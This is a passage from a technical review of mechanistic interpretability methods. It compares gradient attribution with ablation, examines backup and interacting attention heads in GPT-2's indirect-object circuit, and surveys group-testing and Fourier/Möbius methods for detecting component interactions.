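On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The even sample is essential. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings, because those neurons are not typical of the rest.

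Both approaches found nearly all of the ten strongest neurons, which is the most relevant result for a search. A set of 256 ablations covers less than 2 percent of the 14,336 neurons in a layer. This is good evidence for using a gradient shortlist, at least in the three layers tested. Measuring every effect accurately is much harder. Bringing the total error below 1 percent of the total effect by checking the largest estimates took 32 ablations per layer for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for name completion and 5,664 for facts.

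### Late layers and early layers

The arithmetic experiments by Sovrano and colleagues show the risk of relying on a short list. In Qwen2-7B, 42 of the 50 strongest coordinates were in two early layers, but EAP-IG's top 50 included none from those layers. Layer 27, the last layer, contained 37 of EAP-IG's top 50, although only four of the 50 strongest were in the last two layers.

Sovrano and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG favors components close to the output, while ablation finds the ones the answer depends on, wherever they are. Saturation could contribute to this difference, since an early component's effect passes through more nonlinear steps. But EAP-IG also compared activations on pairs of prompts, whereas the ablations inserted average values and counted changed answers. So part of the disagreement may come from the choice of intervention rather than from the gradient.

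MechaRule avoided most of the damage by keeping a very long list, which left the real screening to the group ablations.

The reliability of gradient estimates can also differ between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and measured effects of whole layers in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 the estimates did not capture the size of the effects. It makes sense to check the estimates against measured effects for a sample of components from every layer before trusting the gradient's ranking in a new model.

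### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using gradients to decide which components to ablate first, and ablations to decide which ones matter. In the million-feature example, a search could combine them like this:

| Stage | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Gradient estimates for all features on 64 pairs | about 256 |
| Separate ablation of the top 220 | 14,080 |
| Group ablation of the other 999,780, in groups of 4,096 | 15,680 |

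The total is about 30,000 passes, only slightly fewer than the 32,320 that binary splitting needs with starting groups of the same size. The gradient saves many passes only if the experimenter skips the third stage or replaces it with the random-subset diagnostic, which needs fewer passes. Skipping it means assuming the gradient missed nothing, and the arithmetic results show how risky that can be.

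The combined search has other advantages. If the shortlist contains all 20 load-bearing features, none of the groups should test positive and the second and third stages can run at the same time. Binary splitting from groups of 4,096 needs at least 13 rounds. Each feature that the gradient missed would add about 13 group tests, or 832 passes. The strongest features are also no longer in the groups, so they can't hide the weaker ones. The dominant coordinate probably did hide weaker ones in MechaRule's searches for ablations that correct mistakes.

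Gradient estimates are less useful when there are few components. Ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 64 prompt pairs takes 9,216 passes, about a minute and a half at a hundred passes a second, so there is little reason to estimate. Gradient estimates also need a score that changes smoothly, such as a difference in log probabilities. A yes-or-no score, such as whether a long answer is correct or whether a safety grader labels it harmful, has no useful gradient, so the experimenter has to find a smooth substitute or use ablations from the start.

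For whole layers, the changes are larger and the straight-line estimate is less trustworthy, so Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching. If that takes too many passes, they recommend patching components in blocks for a single prompt pair and in random subsets for many pairs. Because the gradient describes an intact model, it can give a score near zero to a backup, a component that takes over when another is removed. Random groups of 4,096 will rarely contain both a component and its backup.

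## Which components do one-at-a-time tests miss because of interactions?

Exact ablations can also miss backup components if the experimenter does them one at a time, and measuring more precisely doesn't help. The best-documented examples come from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Researchers ablated whole groups of heads while working out its circuit by hand, so we can compare those results with single ablations.

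### How researchers found the backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once. The score is the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averages 3.56, and the model prefers the right name on 99.3 percent of prompts. The 26 heads in the circuit form seven groups:

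- Three duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Four induction heads detect it by another route, with help from two previous token heads.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this signal to turn later heads away from "John".
- Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads push against the name they attend to.
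- Eight backup name mover heads copy the name when the regular name movers are missing.

Most groups of heads have several members that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked for copies they had overlooked by ablating all three name movers at once. The score fell by only 5 percent. They then repeated their search with the name movers ablated and identified the eight strongest new heads as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating the three name movers and eight backups together does almost twice as much damage as the sum of the 11 heads' separate effects.

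A sufficiency test would not have revealed the backups. A simpler circuit without backups or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's score when everything else was ablated, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which ablates the same heads in the circuit alone and in the whole model and compares the scores. If the circuit lacks a backup, its score will fall more than the whole model's. The 26-head circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a greedy search for the worst set found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score, so the circuit is incomplete.

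*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two ways in which removing a cause can change nothing. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together and either one alone would have broken it, that is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's matters only if Suzy doesn't throw, which is preemption. Backup heads are a case of preemption. An experimenter who has found the primary component can ablate it and search again, as Wang and colleagues did. Overdetermination is harder to find because no single ablation reveals a component to start from. Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Qin and colleagues later found four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that look like a clear case, since any one of them is enough to keep the model working.

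### The two parts of a measured effect

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that an ordinary patching experiment measures the sum of two quantities: a pure effect, which passes through the component alone, and an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. It takes four runs to separate them:

1. the clean prompt
2. the clean prompt, with component c overwritten by its activation from the corrupt prompt
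3. the corrupt prompt
4. the corrupt prompt, with component c restored to its activation from the clean prompt

The three quantities are differences between the scores:

measured effect = run 1 − run 2

pure effect = run 4 − run 3

interaction with the rest = measured effect − pure effect = run 1 − run 2 − run 4 + run 3

All components share runs 1 and 3, so N components need 2N + 2 passes per prompt pair instead of N + 2. The results below are averages over 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. The corrupt prompts contain three different random names.

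| Head | Group | Pure effect | Interaction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, but it is only 12th by measured effect because the intact model performs so well without it. L9H6 is second by pure effect but 142nd by measured effect. An experimenter who removed it from the intact model would conclude that it harms performance.

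This interaction has the opposite sign from the pairwise interaction used so far. Suppose A and B, the backup pair from the earlier examples, work side by side and B is the entire rest of the model. Then A's measured effect is 1 and its pure effect is 5, so its interaction with the rest is −4, while the pairwise interaction is +4.

Ranking by pure effect would miss other heads. L8H6 has the largest measured effect of any head, but restoring it alone does nothing because a name mover has to act on its signal. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are in the top 26 by measured effect, but only one is in the top 26 by pure effect. By contrast, the four backups that most resemble name movers rank higher by pure effect (4th to 12th) than by measured effect (15th to 128th).

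Both tests miss some backups. Removing L11H2 from the intact model raises the score by 0.36, and restoring it in the corrupt run lowers the score by the same amount, so its interaction with the rest of the model is about zero. But once the three name movers have been removed, removing L11H2 lowers the score by 0.24. Restoration can't reveal this because it copies the head's output from the clean run, when the head wasn't acting as a backup. By contrast, three of the four backups that look most like name movers have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. A negative interaction with the rest of the model therefore doesn't identify which component a backup compensates for.

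### When are interactions small?

Interactions arise because the score responds to changes along a curve. Suppose the score is the square of the component's output plus the output of the rest, and that between the corrupt and the clean prompt the component goes from 0 to 2 and the rest from 0 to 3. The four runs score 25, 9, 0 and 4, so the measured effect is 16, the pure effect is 4 and the interaction is 12. If both changes were half as large, the scores would be 6.25, 2.25, 0 and 1, and the interaction would be only 3. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version:

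size of interaction ≤ (change in component) × (change in the rest) × (largest curvature of the score)

The interaction is zero if the score responds in a straight line, and small if the two prompts produce similar activations. To see how much this matters in practice, they ranked the attention heads by measured effect and by pure effect and calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

| Task and corrupt prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
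|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular and plural exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than, starting year changed to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three random names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three random names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than, starting year changed to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

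In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

Using similar prompts can also hide components. When the corrupt prompt exchanges the two names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by measured effect, including L5H5, which ranks second when the names are random. With the names exchanged, both prompts still repeat a name in the same place, so heads that detect the repetition probably produce nearly the same output for each.

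Researchers often test search methods on small transformers compiled from programs, because the true circuit is known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions in 99 of 129 such models. A method that relies on additivity will therefore probably perform better on these models than on a trained language model.

### When ablating more does less damage

The IOI results also violate monotonicity, the assumption in group testing that ablating more components never reduces the effect. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the score by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

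Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the score by 1.44 if the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been ablated. The intact model scores about 3.6. Ablating every head brings the score near zero, meaning the model favors neither name. Ablating only the circuit brings it to about −1.2, meaning the model favors the wrong name, probably because the remaining heads still process the real prompt, in which the wrong name appears twice.

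Whether this reversal harms a search depends on the threshold. If a group had to change the score by 4 to count as positive, a splitting search that began with the whole model would get a negative result and stop, even though a smaller group within the model would pass. With a threshold of 1.5, both would test positive and the search would continue.

Reversals in small groups are more troublesome. Removing L8H6 lowers the score by 1.21, and removing L10H7 raises it by 1.25. Their pairwise interaction is 0.63, so removing both lowers the score by only about 0.6. Each head's individual effect therefore exceeds a threshold of 1, but their combined effect does not. COMP, which rules out every member of a group that tests negative, would discard both heads.

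Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already found a similar reversal with connections between components. For both IOI and Greater-Than, cutting every connection in the model had less effect than cutting only those in the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from another prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros.

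Zero ablation doesn't guarantee monotonicity, though. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports zero ablations of pairs of heads in a small transformer that classifies particle collisions. For two heads in the first layer, the drops in score from ablating each head alone add up to 2.24, so at least one of them must be 1.12 or more. Ablating both heads together lowers the score by only 0.73. The paper describes this as redundancy, but it also violates monotonicity.

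### Redundancy in one study, synergy in another

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how components combine. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated each of 4,065 features in one layer of Geneformer, a model of gene activity, and recorded the effects on features in later layers. To study combinations, Kendiukhov chose only eight of the about 11 billion possible sets of three features and ablated every subset of each. In seven of the eight sets, all three features relate to the same biological process.

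This gave 5,000 cases, each measuring the effect of one set on one later feature. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1 percent of cases, about equal in 5.8 percent, and larger in seven cases (0.14 percent). The joint effect averaged about 74 percent of the sum for pairs and 59 percent for sets of three. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are highly redundant and that the model has no logical gates that require several of them at once.

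Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small and found heads that matter mainly in combination. They start with the ten heads ablated and measure how much the score gains when they restore one. The gain depends on which of the other nine are already back, and they divide it into three parts:

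- **Unique:** the smallest gain in any of these situations.
- **Redundant:** the gain when the head is restored first, minus the smallest gain.
- **Synergistic:** the largest gain, minus the gain when the head is restored first.

Restoring L10H0 before any other head lowers the score by 0.24, but restoring it when the most favorable set of other heads is in place raises the score by 0.78. The difference, 1.02, is its synergistic part. L9H9 and L4H11 also depend on other heads. Each adds about zero when restored first, but in its most favorable set, L9H9 adds about 0.5 and L4H11 about 0.4.

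Much of the disagreement arises because Kendiukhov measures the effect of removing components from the intact model, while Aghilar and colleagues measure the effect of restoring them to an ablated one. Suppose a model gains 5 points only when two components both work. Removing either one from the intact model lowers the score by 5, and removing both also lowers it by 5, which is less than the sum of 10, so Kendiukhov would call the pair redundant. Restoring either one to the ablated model adds nothing, and restoring both adds 5, which is more than the sum of 0, so Aghilar and colleagues would call the same pair synergistic. Synergy outweighs redundancy in 35 of their 45 pairs. If they measured removals instead, the joint effect of most pairs would tend to be smaller than the sum of the individual effects, as it is for Geneformer's features.

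Kendiukhov's result is therefore evidence against backups among these features, because backups make the joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects. It is not evidence against joint requirements, which make the joint effect smaller than that sum.

The unit of measurement could also explain part of the shortfall. Kendiukhov measured the effects of single features with Cohen's d, which is an average change divided by its spread. Suppose the experiment on sets of three used the same unit, with the spread calculated from the changes across cells. If the effects were perfectly additive, equal in size and independent, the average would grow in proportion to the number of features, but the spread would grow only with the square root of that number. The joint d would then be 1/√2 (71 percent) of the sum of the single-feature values for two features and 1/√3 (58 percent) for three,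 very close to the reported 74 and 59 percent.

The two studies also chose different kinds of components. Features related to the same process plausibly do similar work, while many of the IOI heads perform successive steps of one computation. Aghilar and colleagues found the strongest synergy between induction heads and S-inhibition heads, which pass on the signal that the induction heads supply. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a matching result when they removed heads. For all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head, removing both had a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Aghilar and colleagues found the strongest redundancy between an induction head and a duplicate token head, which detect the repeated name by different routes.

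Whether a head is invisible to single tests also depends on the test. L9H9 gives three different answers:

| Test of L9H9 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove it from the intact model | −0.29 |
| Copy its clean output into the corrupt run | +2.58 |
| Restore it with the other nine heads ablated | −0.05 |

The second test inserts an output, the name "Mary", that L9H9 had already selected with the help of the S-inhibition heads. In the third, L9H9 has to select a name without those heads and probably lacks the information about which one to copy. Aghilar and colleagues' description of L10H0, L9H9 and L4H11 as nearly invisible to single-component patching holds only for the third test. Vaidvanathan and colleagues rank the 144 heads by the effect of removing each from the intact model, and these three come 10th, 12th and 7th, respectively.

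Both kinds of interaction occur between larger parts of a model. In the Greater-Than task, ablating the second MLP block of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.37 and ablating the third lowers it by 0.52, but ablating both lowers it by 1.11, which is more than the sum of the separate effects. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and MLP neurons together in an 8-billion-parameter medical model and found a joint effect 24 percent below the sum, though it measured this only once.

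### Three patterns and their effect on each design

Most of these cases resemble one of three simple patterns, shown below with invented scores for two components, A and B. The backup and cancelling pairs are the same as before. The last column shows each component's average effect, estimated by a regression on random masks that ablate 2 percent of components.

| Pattern | Score with none, A, B, both ablated | Loss from removing A, B | Gain from restoring A, B | Regression estimate for A, B |
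|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 10, 9, 10, 5 | 1, 0 | 5, 4 | 1.08, 0.08 |
| Joint requirement | 10, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 4.9, 4.9 |
| Cancellation | 10, 8, 12, 10 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |

Backups, components that can take over when another is removed, are the main problem for one-at-a-time removal. Group tests also miss them once a split puts the component and its backup in different groups, and regression on sparse masks does hardly better than single removals.

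**Joint requirements** are easy to find by removal, and they suit group testing because any group that contains either component is positive. But they cause errors in regression. The estimates in the table predict a loss of 9.8 when both components are missing, almost twice the true loss of 5. Dense masks can also hide a joint requirement. If ten components are all necessary and each mask ablates each one independently with probability 1/2, the other nine are all intact in only one mask in 512, so removing the tenth almost never changes the result.

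**Cancellation** can hide effects from group tests, which measure only their sum, but not from single tests or regression. The two components in the table do not interact, because their effects add exactly, to a total of zero. L8H6 and L10H7, from a real model, are a less tidy example because they have opposite signs but also interact somewhat.

Removing each component once and restoring it once would catch all three simple patterns for about twice the usual number of passes. But in real circuits, a backup can stay hidden from both tests, as L11H2 does, and larger sets can be so redundant that hardly any member matters alone. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested connections within IOI circuits in eight language models. In the median model, none of the connections mattered individually. After extra training designed to concentrate the behavior in fewer connections, still only 15 percent did,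 although cutting the whole circuit reduced accuracy to 52 percent and cutting the same number of random connections left it at 98 percent.

Even measuring every component's individual effect exactly may not identify a group that together reproduces the network's behavior. In a model of the fruit fly's visual system, *FlyHack* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 604 connections, then kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. It took a median of 320 connections, more than half, to reproduce the full model's response on at least six of eight test clips.

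The direct remedy is to test components in pairs, which is feasible for attention heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and testing them all on 64 prompt pairs takes about 660,000 forward passes, or less than two hours at a hundred passes a second. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and testing those would take about 10,000 years at the same rate. Pairwise tests would still miss the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B.

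## Can interactions be found without testing every combination?

A million features form about 500 billion pairs, or roughly 2^39, which is far too many to test separately. By the counting argument from group testing, however, 39 yes-or-no tests could in principle single out one pair. More tests are needed if the two features back each other up, because they then affect the score only when both are missing. If each mask ablates a random 5 percent of the features, only one mask in 400 ablates both. Each test then provides only about 0.025 bits of information, which raises the minimum to about 1,540 tests. If each mask ablates a random half of the features, one in four ablates both, and the minimum is only 48.

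### How the ablation share exposes backups

Let a be 1 if a mask ablates feature A and 0 if it doesn't, and define b in the same way for feature B. For a perfect backup pair, the score is

f = 1 − ab

Ablating A alone leaves B intact, so the score stays at 1 and the test shows no effect. Suppose instead that random masks each ablate a share p of all features. A share p of the masks that ablate A also ablate B, so the average score is 1 − p when A is ablated and 1 when it is kept. The estimated effect of A is therefore −p, and so is the effect of B. If p is 5 percent, each feature's estimated effect is only a twentieth of the effect of ablating both.

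An experimenter can look for these small single effects or add a column to the regression for every pair, with a 1 in each mask that ablates both members. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, calls the second approach lifting and proves that gradients and single-component measurements cannot identify a pure interaction, however many of them there are. If the noise in each score is as large as the damage from losing the pair, the two approaches need roughly this many masks:

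through single effects: 25 / (p³(1 − p))

through pair columns: 49 / (p²(1 − p)²)

By chance alone, the largest effect among a million features is about five standard errors, and the largest among their 500 billion pairs is about seven. The numbers 25 and 49 are the squares of these values.

| Share ablated | Masks that ablate both | Apparent effect of each feature | Masks needed, single effects | Masks needed, pair columns |
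|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1 in 2,500 | −0.02 | 3.2 million | 128,000 |
| 5 percent | 1 in 400 | −0.05 | 211,000 | 22,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 100 | −0.10 | 28,000 | 6,000 |
| 50 percent | 1 in 4 | −0.50 | 400 | 780 |

The number of candidate pairs matters little here, since it only raises the threshold from five standard errors to seven. The share matters far more, since doubling it while it is small cuts the number of masks needed about eightfold for single effects and fourfold for pair columns. At 5 percent, 22,000 masks on 64 prompt pairs take 1.4 million forward passes, compared with 64 million for testing each feature separately. But storing one estimate per pair takes about two terabytes, and a million features form 167 quadrillion sets of three.

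Lifting also brings back aliasing. With 1,000 masks at a 5 percent share, about 8 percent of pairs never appear together in any mask, and many others appear together in exactly the same masks as another pair. Erramilli therefore recommends using new masks to test any interaction the regression finds and, if necessary, designing those masks to distinguish it from the pairs it is aliased with.

Larger redundant groups need even denser masks. If damage occurs only when d components are all missing, each one has an apparent effect of p^(d−1) times the joint effect, where p is the share of components removed. For the four redundant neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, each neuron's apparent effect is 1/8 of the joint effect when 50 percent of components are removed, but only about 1/8,000 when 5 percent are removed.

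To find backups, an experimenter should ablate the largest share of components at which the score still varies usefully between masks. But dense masks that ablate 50 percent of components miss the earlier pair that violates heredity, in which ablating both components undoes the damage from ablating either one. At 5 percent, each of the two has an apparent effect of −2.7. Running one sparse and one dense set of masks covers both cases. If a component's apparent effect is larger in the dense set, it probably has a backup, although the comparison doesn't identify which component is the backup.

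### Writing the score as a sum of interactions

Methods that avoid listing every combination start by rewriting the score f(S), where S is the set of ablated components, as a sum with one term for every possible set T. The Möbius expansion is

f(S) = sum of m(T) over every T contained in S

A term m(T) counts only if the mask ablates every member of T. In the Fourier expansion, every term always counts, but its sign depends on the mask:

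f(S) = sum over every T of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

The sign is positive if the mask ablates an even number of T's members and negative if it ablates an odd number. The earlier backup pair, with scores of 10 when intact, 9 without A, 10 without B and 5 without both, has these terms:

| Set T | Möbius, counting ablated components | Möbius, counting intact components | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 5 | 8.5 |
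| A | −1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| A and B | −4 | −4 | −1 |

The score without A and B is 5, which is 10 − 1 + 0 − 4 using the first column and 8.5 − 1.5 − 1 − 1 using the Fourier column. The Fourier terms for A alone and B alone are half their main effects in a full factorial design, which are 3 and 2. The second column starts from a model with everything ablated and adds each term whose members are all intact.

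The expansions need different numbers of terms to describe redundancy. For the four neurons, the first Möbius version needs two terms, a constant and one for the whole set, while the Fourier version needs all 16. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a condition met only when d variables are all true needs 2^d Fourier terms.

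The Fourier expansion handles noise better. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, list the conversion between the two:

m(T) = (−2)^|T| × (sum of F over every set that contains T)

For the pair, this gives 4 × (−1) = −4. Errors are multiplied in the same way. For four components the factor is 16, so an error of 0.1 in the Fourier term becomes an error of 1.6 in the Möbius term.

### Group tests that find interactions

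If each term in the score counts only when all its components are intact, ablating a group removes every term with at least one member in that group, and the score drops by the sum of those terms. The two components in an interaction can then be identified from the groups that remove it, much as group testing identifies a pair of infected soldiers from pooled samples.

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) used this idea to explain how a model's output depends on its input words. In their example, a sentiment model gives the movie review "Her acting never fails to impress" a score of 0.98, which drops to −0.96 without "never". The individual terms for "never" and "fails" are both strongly negative, but the term for the pair is strongly positive. For an input of n words, with K nonzero terms of at most t words each, the method needs a number of masks proportional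 to K × t × log n, and the model can be run on all the masked inputs at once. This guarantee assumes that the nonzero terms are scattered at random over the possible sets of words.

Erginbas and colleagues remove that assumption by using binary splitting. Their adaptive method finds s terms of at most d components among n in a number of tests proportional to

s × d × log(n/d)

If the 20 features in the million-feature example form ten backup pairs, each pair has three terms, so s is 30 and d is 2. With base-2 logarithms, the formula gives about 1,100 tests. It omits a constant factor, so the true number could be several times larger. The method depends on measuring the size of each effect. Erginbas and colleagues note that with only yes-or-no results, the number of tests has to grow exponentially with the number of features in each interaction.

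This would greatly reduce the number of tests, but the method also needs exact scores and assumes that no group of terms it encounters sums to zero. Backups violate the second assumption. In the table, the two terms that contain B are 4 and −4, which sum to zero because ablating B alone changes nothing. If the search splits on B before A, it discards both terms and reports that A contributes 5 by itself, although ablating A alone lowers the score by only 1. Defining terms by which components are ablated, rather than which are intact, would reduce a perfect backup pair to a single term besides the constant, but each test would then ablate nearly the whole model. Erginbas and colleagues tested their method on simulated networks derived from digital circuits and metabolic reactions, which give exact answers, and not on language models.

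### Error-correcting codes

Noise was the practical obstacle for the 2024 method. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that it fails in practice because the Möbius expansion amplifies noise, and they switch to the Fourier expansion. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, also looks for interactions among inputs such as words or sentences. It has four steps:

1. Run 256 masks chosen so that a calculation on their scores gives 256 sums, with every Fourier term landing in one of the sums at random. If only a few terms are large, many sums contain just one of them.
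2. Choose a set of inputs and rerun the 256 masks with those inputs swapped, masked for unmasked and the reverse. A term changes sign if the set contains an odd number of its members. Repeat this with other sets.
3. For each sum with a single large term, work out from the pattern of sign changes which inputs the term involves.
4. Subtract that term from the other sums that contain it, which may leave another large term on its own, and continue.

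These steps extend the factorial designs described earlier. Terms that share a sum are called aliases, and a foldover is the special case of step 2 in which the experimenter swaps every input.

The pattern of sign changes can identify a term. With eight inputs, for example, the first swap could cover inputs 5–8, the second inputs 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the third inputs 2, 4, 6 and 8. A term for input 6 alone changes sign on the first and third swaps but not the second, and no other single input has that pattern. The term for inputs 3 and 6 together changes sign on all three swaps, but so does the term for input 8 alone, so three swaps are not enough to identify pairs. SPEX chooses its swaps using an error-correcting code, which engineers use to repair garbled transmissions. For n inputs, about 5 × log₂ n swaps are then enough to identify terms with up to five members.

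Kang and colleagues repeat the procedure three times, so it takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n masks in total, or 38,000 for 1,000 inputs. They reached about 1,000 inputs at most, compared with about 20 for earlier methods that list every interaction. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output up to 20 percent better than methods that score each input separately. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, and so 341,376 possible sets of three, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

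The formula gives only about 77,000 masks for a million features. But each mask removes a random half of the input, and a language model is much more likely to keep working without half the words in a long review than without half of its own components. The 256 sums also have to separate the large terms, which is harder if each redundant group of four contributes 15 terms besides the constant.

### Decision trees and the hierarchy assumption

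ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs about tenfold by making more assumptions about the interactions. Butler and colleagues run random masks and fit gradient boosted trees to the scores, adding small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree that splits on whether a mask keeps A and then on whether it keeps B can represent an interaction between them. A known algorithm converts the trees into Fourier terms, and about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. With several hundred inputs, ProxySPEX predicted outputs roughly 15 to 25 percent better than a Lasso without interactions.

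Decision trees choose one split at a time, so they find an interaction easily only if at least one of its components looks useful alone. This approach works if interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a big set of components has a large term, its subsets do too. This assumption is similar to heredity in classical screening.

To test whether subsets of important interactions also tend to be important, Butler and colleagues used SPEX to list the largest Fourier terms for 20 examples from a sentiment task and 20 from an image-captioning task. For each term, they calculated what share of the sets made by removing one member were also on the list. For example, if the list has the constant, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three score 1 and {1, 3} scores one half because {3} is missing, so the average is 7/8. On the real examples, the average was consistently above 80 percent.

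This is useful evidence, but the 80 percent average overstates how hierarchical the interactions are, because it includes single inputs, which score 100 percent whenever the constant term is on the list. If half the terms were single inputs, the rest would need to average only 60 percent for the overall average to reach 80. A stricter measure, which counts a term only if all of its subsets are on the list, fell as the list got longer. The experiments also covered only words and image patches, and heads or features may behave differently.

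The result also depends on the masks. At a 50 percent share, the four redundant neurons would look perfectly hierarchical because all 15 terms have the same size. At 5 percent, the single effects almost disappear, so a tree would have no basis for choosing its first split. The hierarchy assumption can therefore hold for dense masks and fail for sparse masks on the same model.

It fails at a 50 percent share for the pair that violates heredity, because the only large term besides the constant is the interaction between the two components. Butler and colleagues simulated a similar case with ten random five-way interactions and no lower-order terms, and the boosted trees did poorly.

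### Interactions among attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to components. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 231 multiple-choice questions on US history, 120 for the search and the rest for testing. They studied the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three layers separately, running 5,000 random masks on the 96 heads in each group. Each mask zeroed about half of the heads and scaled up the outputs of the others to compensate. Running the masks took about two and a half hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU.

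The experiment used the fitted terms to choose which heads to keep when pruning the model to a given size. ProxySPEX's choices had higher test accuracy than both the Lasso's and the best of 5,000 random choices, in all three parts of the model and at all three sizes. But with only 111 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers.

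Restricting the search to a few layers is a good way to avoid the problem of dense masks. Each mask removes half of the 96 heads, which is less than 5 percent of the model's 1,024, but any given pair is still removed together in about a quarter of the masks. However, the search cannot find a backup in another part of the model. It also took no fewer tests than testing every pair directly, since 96 heads have only 4,560 pairs, although the 5,000 masks also provided information about larger interactions.

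Bair and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with their own Lasso method in a search for math heads in the same model. Each method chose five heads, and the table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the researchers ablated them.

| Method | Heads searched | Masks | Drop on word problems | Drop on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| Lasso | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 | 61.2 |
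| Lasso | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 | 46.1 |

The Lasso did about as well as ProxySPEX with fewer masks and many more candidates. ProxySPEX was hampered by having a tenth of the masks from the original experiment, but helped by searching only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two heads that account for most of the damage. The result suggests that modeling interactions is unnecessary for finding a few dominant heads, but it provides little evidence about finding backups.

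### Removing a known set first

Backups are easier to find if the experimenter already knows which components they replace. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each candidate component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known primary set P, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows. Removing all of P while leaving almost everything else intact exposes P's backups without disabling half the model.

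Let z(M) be the model's scores for all possible next words after ablating the set M. For candidate u, the ranking uses

growth of u = E[z(P) − z(P and u)] − E[z(∅) − z(u)]

E measures the size of a change as its variance across words, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts and token positions. The method therefore doesn't require the right answer or gradients.

The Möbius expansion shows what the second measurement adds. Suppose P contains A and C. In the intact model, ablating u reveals only its own term, m(u). After the removal of A and C, the change is

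m(u) + m(u, A) + m(u, C) + m(u, A, C)

To test whether a component u interacts with a group of components P, we can measure how much removing u changes the network's behavior, once with P intact and once with P removed. The difference between the two changes is the sum of every interaction between u and the members of P. Suppose u takes over only when two members of P, A and C, are both missing. Testing pairs would miss this because u's pairwise interactions with A and C are zero, but the three-way interaction still appears in the sum. Testing N candidates for u takes 2N + 2 evaluations, however many components P contains. The method can still miss interactions with opposite signs, because they can cancel in the sum.

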